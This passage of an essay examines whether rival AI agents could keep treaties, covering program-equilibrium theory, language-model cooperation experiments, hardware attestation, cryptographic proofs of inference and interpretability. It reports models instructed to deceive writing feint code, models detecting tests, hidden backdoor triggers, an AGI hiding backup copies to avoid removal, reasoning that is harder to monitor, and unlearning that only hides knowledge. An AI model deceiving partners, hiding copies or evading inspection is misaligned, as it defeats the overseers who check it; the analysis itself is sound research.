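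*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) replaces program text with adjustable numbers, like a neural network's weights. In the simplest model, each player has one number, and its chance of cooperating depends on both players' numbers. Each player keeps adjusting its own number to raise its own score. With the payoffs used here, the paper's formula shows that if both players start with a 50% chance of cooperating, these selfish adjustments lead towards cooperation when each player's behaviour responds to the other's number more than 3/7 as strongly as to its own.

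This result is encouraging but limited. The model's rules fix the strength of the response, so neither player can decide to stop responding. This builds in much of the commitment the players need. When Todorov and colleagues had a neural version learn the strength, starting from zero, it did not reliably find the cooperative setting.

### Which bargains can programs sustain?

Tennenholtz's main theorem is that, in any game with a finite number of players and moves, program equilibria can sustain any scores the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, at random if they like, provided that each player gets at least a certain minimum. A player's minimum is the highest score it can secure when all the others are trying to keep its score as low as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 1 point, because a player whose opponent defects can always defect too.

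The proof extends the copy-matching idea. All the players submit the same program, which contains the agreed moves and a list of punishments. If one player submits anything else, the other programs detect the difference and apply the punishment meant for that player, so no court or police force has to step in. The proof rules out a gain only for a player that breaks the agreement alone, so two players that break it together might both gain.

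The theorem permits many bargains, including lopsided ones. Oesterheld gives Filan the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs used here, the first player would average 1.8 points and the second 3.8. The first player still has reason to keep the bargain, because if it leaves, the other program will always defect and the first player will get only 1 point. If the favoured player cooperated only one-third of the time, its partner would average 1 point and have nothing to lose by leaving.

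Reading source code can therefore make an unfair treaty as stable as a fair one, and it might even encourage unfair treaties. Suppose one agent is the first to publish an unchangeable program, which cooperates 40% of the time if the other agent always cooperates and defects otherwise. The other agent gets 1.2 points by accepting these terms and 1 by refusing, so it does better to accept. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites earlier research that found a similar problem, in which agents able to simulate each other can end up worse off because simulation makes new threats possible.

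Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. If the other player submits a program that always defects, no program can do better than defect in return. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if a pair of moves is an equilibrium of the original game, two programs that always make those moves are an equilibrium of the program game. So agents that can read each other's code may cooperate fairly, cooperate on unequal terms or not cooperate at all, and the theorems do not determine which.

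Duclaux and colleagues also ran simulations that started with random mixtures of eight programs and let the higher-scoring ones become more common. Every run ended in full cooperation, as did 97.5% of runs with a different set of ten programs. Cooperation therefore seems easy to reach once programs that reward it are available, but the researchers chose which programs to include. Agents in real use might be less well behaved, and tests of language models in similar games have found deception as well as cooperation.

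### What if a player can replace its program?

All these results assume that the program a player submits is the one that runs. In Tennenholtz's version, the players hand their programs to a shared computer and can't change anything afterward. To see why this matters, suppose two agents sign a two-year treaty, which means playing the Prisoner's Dilemma once a year. At the start of the first year they exchange copy-matching programs, which read each other and cooperate, so each agent scores 3.

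If nobody can replace a program, the same thing happens in the second year, and each agent finishes with 6 points. But if each agent can secretly replace its program between the two years, and the programs do not read each other again, the agents are back in the original dilemma. Each agent scores more by installing a program that always defects, whether or not the other has done the same, so both switch, and neither can use what it read in the first year to punish the other.

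| Can the agents replace their programs? | First year | Second year | Total for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Yes, in secret | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Yes, but the programs read each other again before acting | 3 | 3 | 6 |

If the treaty had no final year, the threat of later retaliation might keep both agents compliant even if either could be secretly replaced, but that threat would give them no advantage over states.

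Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If both players can always change what their programs do without changing anything the other side can observe, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. This holds however much else the players learn about each other, because neither would notice a change in the other's behaviour.

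An agent might be able to break a bargain without changing its program. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) describes two cars that decide who goes first at a junction by inspecting each other's programs and reading a common signal. An owner could cheat by making their car misread the signal, while leaving the program that the other car inspected unchanged. Agents also need to know that the code they have seen is the code that is running, which is a separate and difficult problem.

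Agents can guard against secret replacement by reading each other's code again just before acting, as in the last row of the table. An agent that installs a defecting program then gets only 1 point in the second year, because the other program detects the change and defects too, so both agents keep their original programs. The agents don't need a permanent ban on replacement to cooperate this year, as long as no one can change a program between the last inspection and the action.

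Reading each other's source code is not enough to preserve a treaty when the agents' interests change, if they can replace their programs. Suppose that by the second year one agent has grown strong enough to get 4 points if both sides defect, while all the other scores stay the same. It now prefers mutual defection to the 3 points it gets under the treaty. If it can replace its program, it will do so openly, and the weaker agent will only learn from inspecting the new code that the treaty is over.

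The two agents could still avoid conflict by striking a new bargain. If the stronger agent cooperated slightly less than half the time and the weaker one always cooperated, the stronger would get a little over 4 points and the weaker a little under 1.5. Both would prefer this to mutual defection, but the weaker agent would lose half of what the first treaty gave it. Repeated inspection lets agents strike a bargain that suits their current strength each time they meet, but it does not hold them to an old one.

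For such a bargain to last, something has to stop the agents from replacing their programs even when they badly want to. An agent might give up the ability to rewrite its own code, but anyone who controlled its hardware could still rewrite it. Two powers might instead build the shared computer that Tennenholtz imagines and hand their programs over to it, but they would have to keep each other from tampering with it for as long as the treaty was meant to last. Anything strong enough to stop a great power from tampering would be close to a ruler over states, which has never existed.

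## What do experiments with AI agents show about keeping bargains?

Theorems about program equilibrium show that programs able to read each other could keep a bargain, but not that anyone can write such programs or read them correctly. In the summer of 2013, entrants in an online tournament attempted both, submitting 21 programs that each played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against every other. Each program received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to choose a move.

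The top three programs in the contest ignored their opponents' code and moved at random, and the winner was biased towards defecting. Glass (2026) concludes in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that the entrants' attempts to analyse each other's code had thoroughly failed.

Luck played a large part, though. Three identical programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28 points. When someone reran the whole tournament 100 times, the original winner came third on average score, the runner-up seventh and the third-placed program sixth. The new leader cooperated with the three programs that always cooperated and defected against all the others. It also waited nine seconds before defecting, so that an opponent trying to run its code would probably time out. The new runner-up had defected in every match of the original tournament. Random play was therefore not the best strategy, but programs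 that mostly defected still scored highest.

### Language models as readers and writers of code

Language models have since become fairly good at reading this kind of code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed 12 models the code of 239 programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best. It was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and revealing program names, and 84% when they had replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

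An accuracy of 88% is impressive but would be low for a treaty. Suppose two sincere agents each cooperate only if they judge the other to be sincere, and each independently gets this wrong 12% of the time. Both would then cooperate in only about 77% of their encounters. The test was also easier than inspecting a treaty partner. The programs averaged 76 lines and were not written to fool a language model. A correct answer showed how a program treats a player that always cooperates, but not whether it would punish cheating.

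Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2 write programs and play against itself. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, both agents wrote a new program, and the two programs played ten rounds. Before writing, an agent could read its opponent's program from the previous stage, and the programs could read each other as they ran. The researchers ran ten matches for each pairing of agents.

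The experiments used the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins of two colours. A player gains 1 point by taking a coin of its own colour, but loses 2 whenever the opponent takes one of that colour. Cooperating means not taking coins of the other player's colour.

Each agent received one of three instructions. "Plain" agents were told to maximise their score, "honest" agents to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and "deceptive" agents were told they could mislead their opponents wherever it helped.

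Plain, deceptive and honest agents all generally scored best against honest ones. The plain and deceptive agents exploited the honest ones only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not score much better than their opponents. These are average scores, so they don't directly show how often the agents cooperated.

Another language model, GPT-4o, sorted the programs by tactic. Deceptive agents most often tried to exploit a weakness in the opponent's previous program. Only they made much use of feints, or code written mainly to mislead. One deceptive agent wrote a program for the Coin Game that listed its own possible moves, predicted a greedy reply to each, and picked the move that left it furthest ahead. Honest agents mostly wrote defences against what their opponent had just tried, and sometimes copied the opponent's code.

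The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, and many ended up as versions of tit for tat. The agents still paid attention to each other between stages, since GPT-4o judged only about 10% of the later programs to be unrelated to the opponent's previous one. But the finished programs relied mostly on the threat of retaliation in later rounds, which states can also use. The experiment is therefore better evidence that language models can manage a repeated relationship than that reading code helps them keep a bargain.

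Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated what would happen if the more successful kinds of agent became more common. In the Coin Game, plain agents took over from every starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of honest agents and of deceptive agents were both stable, so whether honesty survived depended on how many agents were honest at the start.

### Promises written in plain language

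Glass argues that when a program asks a language model to summarise its opponent's code and then acts on the summary, the program's behaviour depends mainly on the summary. Glass therefore wrote nine strategies in ordinary English instead of code, using about 500 words in total. Human treaties are also prose that someone has to interpret, so in this respect the experiment resembles them more than a contest between programs does.

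In each encounter, one player, the dictator, controlled 60 units of a resource and either took everything or shared it equally. The dictator's choice could depend on the text of the other player's strategy. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, read both strategies and decided what the dictator's strategy required. Every strategy played against every other strategy, and against a copy of itself, in both roles.

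| Strategy | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the other would share with me | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, unless they are too generous to defectors | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | Share with strategies that reciprocate | 56.3 |
| Anti-exploiter | Share with strategies that seem cooperative or kind | 55.6 |
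| Universalizability | Share if copies of the other strategy would share with each other | 55.6 |
| Intelligence | Share with strategies whose choices depend on the other player | 52.9 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always take | 40.4 |

All seven conditional strategies beat the two unconditional ones, Selfish and Generous. Selfish came last because only Generous would share with it. Generous did badly because four of the nine strategies took everything from it.

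The scores depend heavily on how much a share is worth. Glass assumes that each extra unit matters less than the one before, so that 60 units are worth 4.11 points and 30 units are worth 3.43. A dictator who shares therefore loses 0.68 points, while the other player gains 3.43, about five times as much. This means a strategy can share with five others for each additional one it persuades to share with it, and still break even.

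This makes cooperation much easier than in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, where cheating a cooperator gains 2 points, as much as each player gains by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. In Glass's game, once each player has had a turn as dictator, the gain from cheating is a quarter of the gain from cooperating. If every unit were equally valuable, the exchange rate would fall to 1 and sharing would create no surplus. Below 1, Selfish becomes the most successful strategy. Two great powers could face a rate below 1 if taking all the resources would let one eliminate the other, because all the resources would then be worth more than twice as much as half of them.

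The exchange rate also means that a cooperative player loses 3.43 points if the judge mistakes its strategy for a selfish one, while a dictator that wrongly shares loses only 0.68. To see how often judges might differ, Glass had two other language models decide all 81 encounters again. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original decision in 79 cases and Claude Fable 5 in 78. The disagreements all concerned fine distinctions, such as whether a strategy was too generous to defectors. This agreement is reassuring, but the test included no strategies written to mislead the judge.

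Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes had to settle questions that the texts left open. When Mirror meets a copy of itself, each will share if the other would, so the rule allows both to share or both to take. The model chose sharing, reasoning that a strategy of reciprocity is cooperative in spirit. Mirror's cooperation with its copy therefore depends on a judge that interprets the rule generously, whereas FairBot's follows from a proof. If two rival agents each used their own judge, at least one judge might not interpret the other agent's rule as generously.

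Cooperative agents could still come into conflict over how to treat a third party, even when they agreed about almost everything else. Two strategies, Cooperation coalition and Chivalry, both share with ordinary cooperators and punish Selfish. But Cooperation coalition also punishes strategies that are too generous, while Chivalry punishes anyone who would take from Generous, so the two take everything from each other. When Glass let successful strategies spread through a population, Chivalry nearly died out in about 80% of 2,000 random starting mixes, and Cooperation coalition nearly died out in the rest.

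Players in Glass's game also can't commit the most obvious kind of treaty violation, publishing one strategy and following another, because the judge always applies the published text.

### What makes language models cooperate?

Glass's strategies were fixed in advance. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let language models choose for themselves and compared several ways of supporting cooperation. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. These models date from 2024 or 2025 and are weaker than the best models of December 2026. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models played a game about contributing to a common fund, one about trusting a partner to share profits, and one in which each player gains by slightly undercutting the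 other.

Earlier studies had found that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less in such games. Tewolde and colleagues found that, with no support, newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. They speculate that this is because developers now train all of these models on text that reasoning models produced. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

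In a game played once, defecting is the correct way to maximise one's own points, which the researchers had asked the models to do, so this defection is not a sign that the models are unusually treacherous. It does suggest that a capable agent with selfish instructions won't keep a bargain out of habit or goodwill and needs an incentive to do so.

Tewolde and colleagues tried four supports:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round after each one.
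- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round but can see how their new partner behaved in the last three. In a fuller version they also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **A mediator.** Players may hand their decision to a third party that has announced in advance what it will do. For example, it might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone.
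- **A contract.** Players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does. With the standard payoffs, a lone defector might have to pay the other player 3 points. It would then finish with 2 points instead of 5, so cooperating would be better.

The models themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts. In the table, 0% means the players did as well as if everyone had defected, and 100% means they did as well as if everyone had cooperated. The last column gives the result after better-scoring models had repeatedly replaced worse ones.

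| Support | Original mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller version | 23% | not calculated |
| Reputation | 32% | not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In theory, rational players using simple strategies could cooperate fully under repetition, the fuller version of reputation, a mediator or a contract. The large gaps between these four mechanisms in the first column therefore come from how the models behaved. For instance, GPT-4o and the small Qwen model often failed to delegate to a mediator even when that was in their interest.

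Reputation worked worst. The models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Showing them more history seemed to make the results worse, although the difference between the two versions is within the margin of error. If agents today handle reputation this badly, a treaty among many parties that seldom deal with the same partner twice would be hard to sustain by reputation alone.

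Contracts did best, and the models were good at writing them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other player did. But the software running the game carried out every contract automatically, so no model could sign one and then refuse to pay. The benchmark shows that language models can design and accept enforceable agreements, but it does not show whether anyone could enforce such agreements against a powerful signatory.

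The 99% for repetition is probably the most interesting result for treaties. Once selection had favoured the better players, contracts and mediators had almost no advantage over meeting the same partner again, which states already do. However, the conditions were favourable, and no player could win outright with a single defection. With the benchmark's payoffs, a player gains by cheating in the Prisoner's Dilemma only when the chance of another round is below one half. The researchers found little difference when they varied that chance between 70% and 90%, but they did not test chances below one half, where a player would be tempted to cheat and leave.

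### How much must agents know about each other?

Most of these experiments let players see either everything about an opponent's strategy or nothing except its past moves. Real agents would usually know part of an opponent's strategy. Duclaux and colleagues studied this case using eight short programs as players, rather than language models. They wrote some of the programs by hand and took the others from earlier work.

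Each program receives a signal instead of its opponent's code, and the signal makes some of the eight possible opponents more likely than others. The researchers measure transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). They also vary the programs' caution. A program with a caution of 0.8 cooperates only if there is at least an 80% chance that its opponent is one it would cooperate with if it knew the opponent's identity.

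Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. When caution was 0.8 and signals were based on how similarly the programs behave, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. When caution was 0.5, the threshold was only 0.14, or 0.07 if signals were based on similarity between the programs' code. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency to cooperate.

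The exact thresholds depend partly on an unsolved problem about the length of mathematical proofs, which affects two of the pairings. Duclaux and colleagues assumed one answer, then repeated the analysis with the other. In the second analysis, full cooperation still appeared at high transparency, but a single threshold no longer separated it from defection.

These results suggest that inspection doesn't have to be perfect for a bargain to hold. But agents with more at stake are likely to be more cautious, and so need better inspection. If real agents have similar thresholds, a small loss of transparency could end a treaty suddenly, for example after an update that makes one agent slightly harder to read. The numbers don't apply to real agents, because these programs only had to tell apart eight known opponents. An inspector of a real AI agent would have no such list, and the agent might be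 trying to look cooperative.

### What the experiments leave out

None of these experiments tests an agreement that lasts for years while the parties change. Each of Glass's strategies made a single decision about each opponent, when it was the dictator. Repeated games in Tewolde and colleagues' benchmark lasted five rounds on average, and Kimi K2's Prisoner's Dilemma matches lasted 100 rounds. The payoffs stayed the same throughout each match, so no player became strong enough to prefer mutual defection to the existing bargain. No one replaced a player mid-match with a successor that had different goals.

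Longer games would help only if researchers also made the players' strength or goals change during play. If each round stood for a year, researchers would need to observe about 1,200 treaty-years without a breakdown to be 95% confident that a treaty's chance of breaking down was below 0.25% a year. That is roughly the rate at which multilateral treaties of the late 1940s lost their first member. Computers could simulate that many years quickly, but the result would depend on how often the researchers chose to change the players' strength or goals, and nobody knows how often such changes would happen among real AI agents.

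## Can one AI agent check what another really is?

Programs that read each other's code can keep a bargain only if each reads the program it will actually face. Two rival AI agents would have no guarantee of that. To verify that another agent is what it says it is and will do what it has promised, an inspector has to establish four things: that the code shown is the code that runs, that the inspector understands what this code will do, that no other copy or device will act differently, and that nobody will change the code after the inspection. If the inspector is 95% sure of each, and the chances of error are independent, it can be only about 81% sure of all four.

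### Is this the code that runs?

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* suggests that AGIs could make copies of themselves and let their counterparts inspect the copies until they were satisfied. A reader asked how the counterpart would know that it had received a true copy. A deceitful agent could train a well-behaved double and hand that over. Letting inspectors read the weights on the machine they are talking to wouldn't rule this out, since that machine could be running the double. Even an honest agent has reason to hesitate to share a full copy, because anyone who had it could search it for weaknesses or put it to work.

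Hardware attestation, the less demanding of the two main remedies, relies on a chip that holds a secret key from its manufacturer. When the machine starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software it is loading, a short number that would almost certainly differ if anyone had altered the software. The chip then signs the fingerprint with its key. A distant inspector can confirm that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches the code the inspector has examined. These systems also encrypt the program's memory, so even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter it. This might reassure the honest agent, because the two sides could load its weights and an inspection program they both trust into a sealed machine that releases only the verdict.

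Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that this protection slowed language models by 4–8% on Nvidia's H100 chips. On the newer B200 chips, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a slowdown of 1–3% for running a model and 10–13% for training one. Asad and Grunseid work at a company called Confidential.ai, and they did not test whether the protection works.

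Other researchers keep breaking these hardware protections. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes a cheap hardware attack that defeated the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, forged the evidence that Intel machines produce for inspectors. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the device they used costs under $200, and no simple software patch will stop the attack. Intel and AMD replied that they don't design against such attacks because they require physical access to the server. A cloud customer might accept that answer, but a treaty partner could not, because the party under inspection owns the building that houses the server and has as long as it likes to carry out an attack.

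Some weaknesses can be exploited without physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* covers a software flaw that also allowed forged evidence. AMD has issued updates for it. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes a more basic gap. Attestation verifies the software on some genuine machine, but doesn't prove that this is the machine the agent is communicating with. A Chinese agent would also be trusting its rival's industry to sign truthfully, since Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American.

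With cryptographic proofs of computation, an inspector does not have to trust the chip. The agent publishes a fingerprint of its weights and, each time it acts, attaches a proof that its output came from those weights and a stated input. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the method. Most of a neural network's computation is adding up huge numbers of products. To check a sum with about a billion terms, the inspector and the agent go through 30 rounds. In each round, the inspector sends a random number, and the agent's reply halves the number of terms still in question. An agent that lied about the total would have to make every later reply fit the lie, and the random numbers make success overwhelmingly unlikely. For steps that are not sums, the agent proves that its values appear in a table of correct answers.

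Such a proof can keep the weights secret. But an inspector can't learn from the weights' fingerprint alone how the model will behave, so someone the inspector trusts must have examined the weights at least once.

Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one is slow. In their survey, Xia and colleagues cite a proof that took 803 seconds on one chip and covered a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (word fragments). The largest models are far bigger. Proving is getting faster, though, and the same survey lists a commercial system that handles 53 tokens a second with a 31-billion-parameter model. Another approach checks the values along a path through the network instead of the whole calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that this takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof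 with a 7-billion-parameter model, but makes the proof nearly 19 times as large.

An agent could record a fingerprint of each action and let the inspector demand proofs for only a random 1% of them. The inspector would have about a 63% chance of catching an agent that cheated in 100 separate actions, but only a 1% chance of catching one that cheated once. Spot checks would therefore suit a treaty on sharing a steady flow of resources much better than one against surprise attack.

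Both methods also need cryptography that lasts as long as the treaty, or that the parties replace in time. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his newsletter *AI #197* that in December 2026 the American government and several large technology companies urged a rapid move to encryption that can resist quantum computers. Xia and colleagues note that some proof systems probably resist them already.

### Reading weights without understanding them

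An inspector with the true weights knows every number in the network and every step of its arithmetic, but still may not know what the network will do. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) explains that researchers understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but not why it leads to the behaviour they see. A training process set the numbers, so the inspector can't look up a line of code that determines whether the agent will keep a treaty.

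The inspector could run the network in many simulated situations and watch how it behaves. But if the agent misbehaves on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of catching it, and a deceitful builder could choose a far rarer trigger, such as a long password. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a model may behave well in a test only because it has detected the test.

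A model's written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. To learn what such a model intends, an inspector has to examine its internal computations.

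Leskelä doubts that AI agents would be good at checking what another agent really is. Systems that emerge from large-scale training might be as opaque to each other as human brains are, though early writers on the subject often expected advanced AI to have an elegant design that another intelligent system could read. AI systems could even understand each other less well than people do. Humans all evolved to live and cooperate in groups, and this shared nature helps them judge one another's honesty. AI systems trained separately, by different methods and in different conditions, might have nothing comparable. Leskelä credits this last point to the AI researcher Richard Ngo.

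The argument about separate training is weaker for today's language models, which learn from much of the same human writing, than for agents that learn mainly by trial and error in separate environments. Leskelä also thinks that agents might redesign themselves to be easier to understand if transparency got them better deals. In that case, the first powerful agents would be poor treaty partners, but their successors would be better. Even then, an agent that understood some subject better than its inspector might be able to hide its intentions in that area.

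Research from the autumn of 2026 suggests that neural networks are less tangled than many people thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of the neurons (small computing units) in one open-weight language model have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative signals are counted separately. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. For a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could tell text that would make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the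 cases they sampled.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared altered models with their originals, neuron by neuron, and showed that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. Their work is probably the closest anyone has come to a treaty inspection. But the auditor had the original model to compare against, and inspectors may not have a trusted earlier version of a rival's agent.

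It is much harder to conclude that nothing is hidden. Part 1 describes a neuron that makes a model more likely to write "John", whether the subject is the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention John. Tigges and colleagues' descriptions were also incomplete. Simulating a neuron's strong signals from its description repaired 73% of the damage caused by switching the neuron off.

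They also found that switching off the weakest 92% of neuron signals raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. This is encouraging for explaining simply how a model usually works, but an inspector cares about the unusual case, and a behaviour that appears once in a century would hardly affect an average. testingthewaters (2026) makes the related objection in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that how hard a network is to interpret depends on the data researchers use, and a treaty is most likely to come under strain in circumstances that no dataset contains.

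The Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports another worry from Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. Neurons that each look harmless could cause harm in combination, so a list of what every neuron does would not guarantee a complete picture. Promises to give up a capability are also hard to check. In Part 2, Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge seemed to hide it rather than remove it, so an agent might sincerely but wrongly report that it had deleted its plans for a weapon.

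An inspector with these tools could catch a careless liar and might catch a careful one. It could not certify that an agent has no intention to defect, because that would require a nearly full understanding of the agent's network. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to make such an understanding its main goal, but has moved much of its effort to problems it can help with sooner. AI agents may become far better inspectors than people are, but they may also become better at hiding things, and nobody knows which ability will improve faster.

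### Hidden copies and earlier arrangements

A proof of computation can show that certain weights produced a certain answer, but not that anyone acted on the answer. For example, a different program might control the agent's missiles.

That program could be another copy of the agent with different instructions. In a passage quoted in The Metasophist's *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, Toby Ord imagines an AGI that hides thousands of backup copies on insecure computers around the world, ready to carry on if someone removes the original. Hidden copies can need little hardware. Asad and Grunseid ran a model with 229 billion parameters on four chips, and a copy that isn't running needs only disk space.

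Leskelä points out that an agent could also cheat without making a copy, by secretly changing something in its surroundings before the inspection. For example, it could build a device that would attack in ten years, then erase its memory of doing so. The inspector would find an agent that honestly intended to keep the peace. Leskelä concedes that a rule against hiding any relevant fact would be impossibly strict, because even tiny differences between what two agents believe could matter.

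Arms inspectors have had an easier job, because they mostly counted missiles and warheads, which are hard to build unseen, and did not have to judge anyone's intentions. A copy of an AI agent is much easier to hide than a missile. When weapons were easy to hide and a treaty had no inspections, countries could cheat on a large scale. The Soviet Union, for example, joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and ran a huge secret programme to make them.

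Inspectors could fall back on counting the things a hidden agent would need. To overturn a treaty between great powers by force, it would probably need factories, weapons or large numbers of chips, all of which use power and take up space. This makes hidden copies less dangerous, unless a small force can do decisive damage. A cyberattack might allow that, since a few machines could be enough to launch one.

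### Staying the same after the inspection

Attestation normally records what a machine loaded when it started, and its owner can load something else later. Repeated inspection, which saved the two-year treaty described earlier, would guard against this. Part of it would take little effort, because the inspector does not have to analyze the weights again if their fingerprint still matches. The fingerprint would also have to cover the agent's instructions, memory and tools, because the same weights can behave very differently when these change.

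An agent that goes on learning would not keep the same fingerprint for long. Its treaty partner would have to insist that it stop changing, or inspect every update. Checking an update should be easier than the first inspection, because the inspector can compare it with a trusted earlier version, as Shone and Dunlap did. But small changes that each look harmless might add up to a different agent. Changes may also come quickly. Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #193* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Astra can directly and usefully edit the weights of language models.

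The more often an agent updates, the more reliable its inspector must be. Suppose an agent updates every week, and one update in 10,000 gets past the inspector with a change that ends the treaty. The hazard rate from this cause alone is about 0.5% a year, twice the figure for the multilateral treaties of the late 1940s, which gives the treaty a half-life of about 133 years. If only one update in 100,000 got past with such a change, the half-life would be about 1,300 years. Whether inspection makes a treaty outlast human ones could therefore depend on how often the inspector misses these changes, which would happen too rarely for anyone to measure beforehand.

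### Leaving the checking to someone else

If two agents can't understand each other, a far more capable system might understand them both. Leskelä considers an arbitrator that would only report whether agents mean what they promise, but not punish anyone. Agents that disagreed about what the law should be might still accept such an arbitrator. If they built it together and watched each other do so, no single agent could easily bias it in secret. The arbitrator would also help with treaties more than with extortion, because an agent that wants to prove it will carry out a threat needs the victim to take part in the verification, and the victim can refuse.

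An arbitrator might have to be enormously more capable than the agents it checks. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and the roundworm *C. elegans* has 302, yet people still can't fully explain how the worm's nervous system works, even with a map of its connections. Leskelä expects that an arbitrator would have to rely partly on an agent's history and on small inconsistencies in its behaviour. The arbitrator would also have to grow whenever the agents did, and running it might eventually take more resources than the agents gained from their agreements.

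Leskelä suggests that the expense might be temporary, because agents would need the arbitrator less once they had made their most valuable commitments. That seems too optimistic for a treaty meant to last centuries, because the agents would keep changing and someone would have to keep checking them. The parties would also have to trust a system far more capable than themselves that neither could understand. Building it together would protect each party from sabotage by the other, but not from a mistake that both overlook.

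An easier option is to pass trust along a chain. In Leskelä's example, agent A trusts agent B because they share many components, and B trusts agent C because they have a history together. A and C can then verify their agreements through B. Longer chains are less reliable. If each agent judges the next correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, all the judgments in a chain of five links will be right only 59% of the time. Agents with the same components may also share blind spots.

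Leskelä cites the Myerson value, a formula from game theory that gives a larger share of the gains to players who enable others to communicate. B, the agent in the middle, would therefore profit from A and C's inability to understand each other, and might not want them to improve. Rival powers might have trouble finding an intermediary they both trust, because each would suspect the other of having corrupted it. They could instead build their agents from the same open-weight model, which would give each side's inspectors a known original to compare the agents with.

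The most practical way around the agents' opacity may be for each to submit a short program to negotiate for it, written so that the other side could read it and prove what it would do. The agents could remain opaque, as could human governments using the same method. A small program would also take far less computation to attest or prove than a network with a trillion weights. The programs could run on a sealed machine that revealed only the agreement they reached, which would protect each side's secrets.

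Simple programs would struggle with complicated terms, though. Leskelä warns that automatic mechanisms are inflexible in unexpected situations, and notes that unusual weather has contributed to false alarms in nuclear warning systems. A more serious problem is that the opaque agent still exists, and could submit an honest negotiator, accept the resulting agreement, and ignore it when the time came to act. Leskelä likewise argues that sending a delegate of any kind helps only if others already believe that the delegate's actions will bind the sender. A short program that anyone can read would solve that problem only if it also controlled something the agent could not take back, such as its weapons or a large deposit.

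## Can treaty terms be enforced exactly?

An agent that lets a readable program control its weapons has in effect built a small enforcing AI. More ambitious plans put both sides' armed forces under the treaty. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill sets out how a single power that dominates the world could make its constitution permanent, then argues that two countries could use much the same method for a treaty.

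1. The parties train an AGI that understands the treaty and has its enforcement as a goal.
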